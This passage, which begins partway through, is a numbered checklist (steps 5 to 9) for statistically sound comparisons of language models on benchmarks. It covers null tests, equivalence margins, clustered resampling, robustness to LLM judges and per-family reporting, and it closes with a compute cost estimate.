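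5. Compare the base model with itself, using two independent sets of answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test of this kind, in which any apparent loss must be noise.
6. Decide in advance which result matters most and how small a difference counts as no loss, for example 3 points. Claim that a model lost nothing only if the whole interval lies within that margin. If several questions share a passage or are rewordings of one another, resample them as a group.
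7. For each pair, report the questions lost and gained, the paired difference with its standard error, and the shares of refused, unreadable and cut-off answers. Add calibration, accuracy on the questions both models attempted, and pass@k for both models at the same values of $k$. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, can do the paired and clustered calculations.
8. If a language model does the grading, repeat the grading with other judges and other instructions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors that ignored this variation were 53% to 70% too small in two applications.
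9. Publish each family's result separately before averaging, and base the uncertainty of the average on the differences between families, not on the total number of questions.

With six families and two prompts, this design needs about 300,000 answers. Tu and colleagues spent about 3,500 GPU-hours on their standardised tests of 39 models, so a well-funded academic group could run it.
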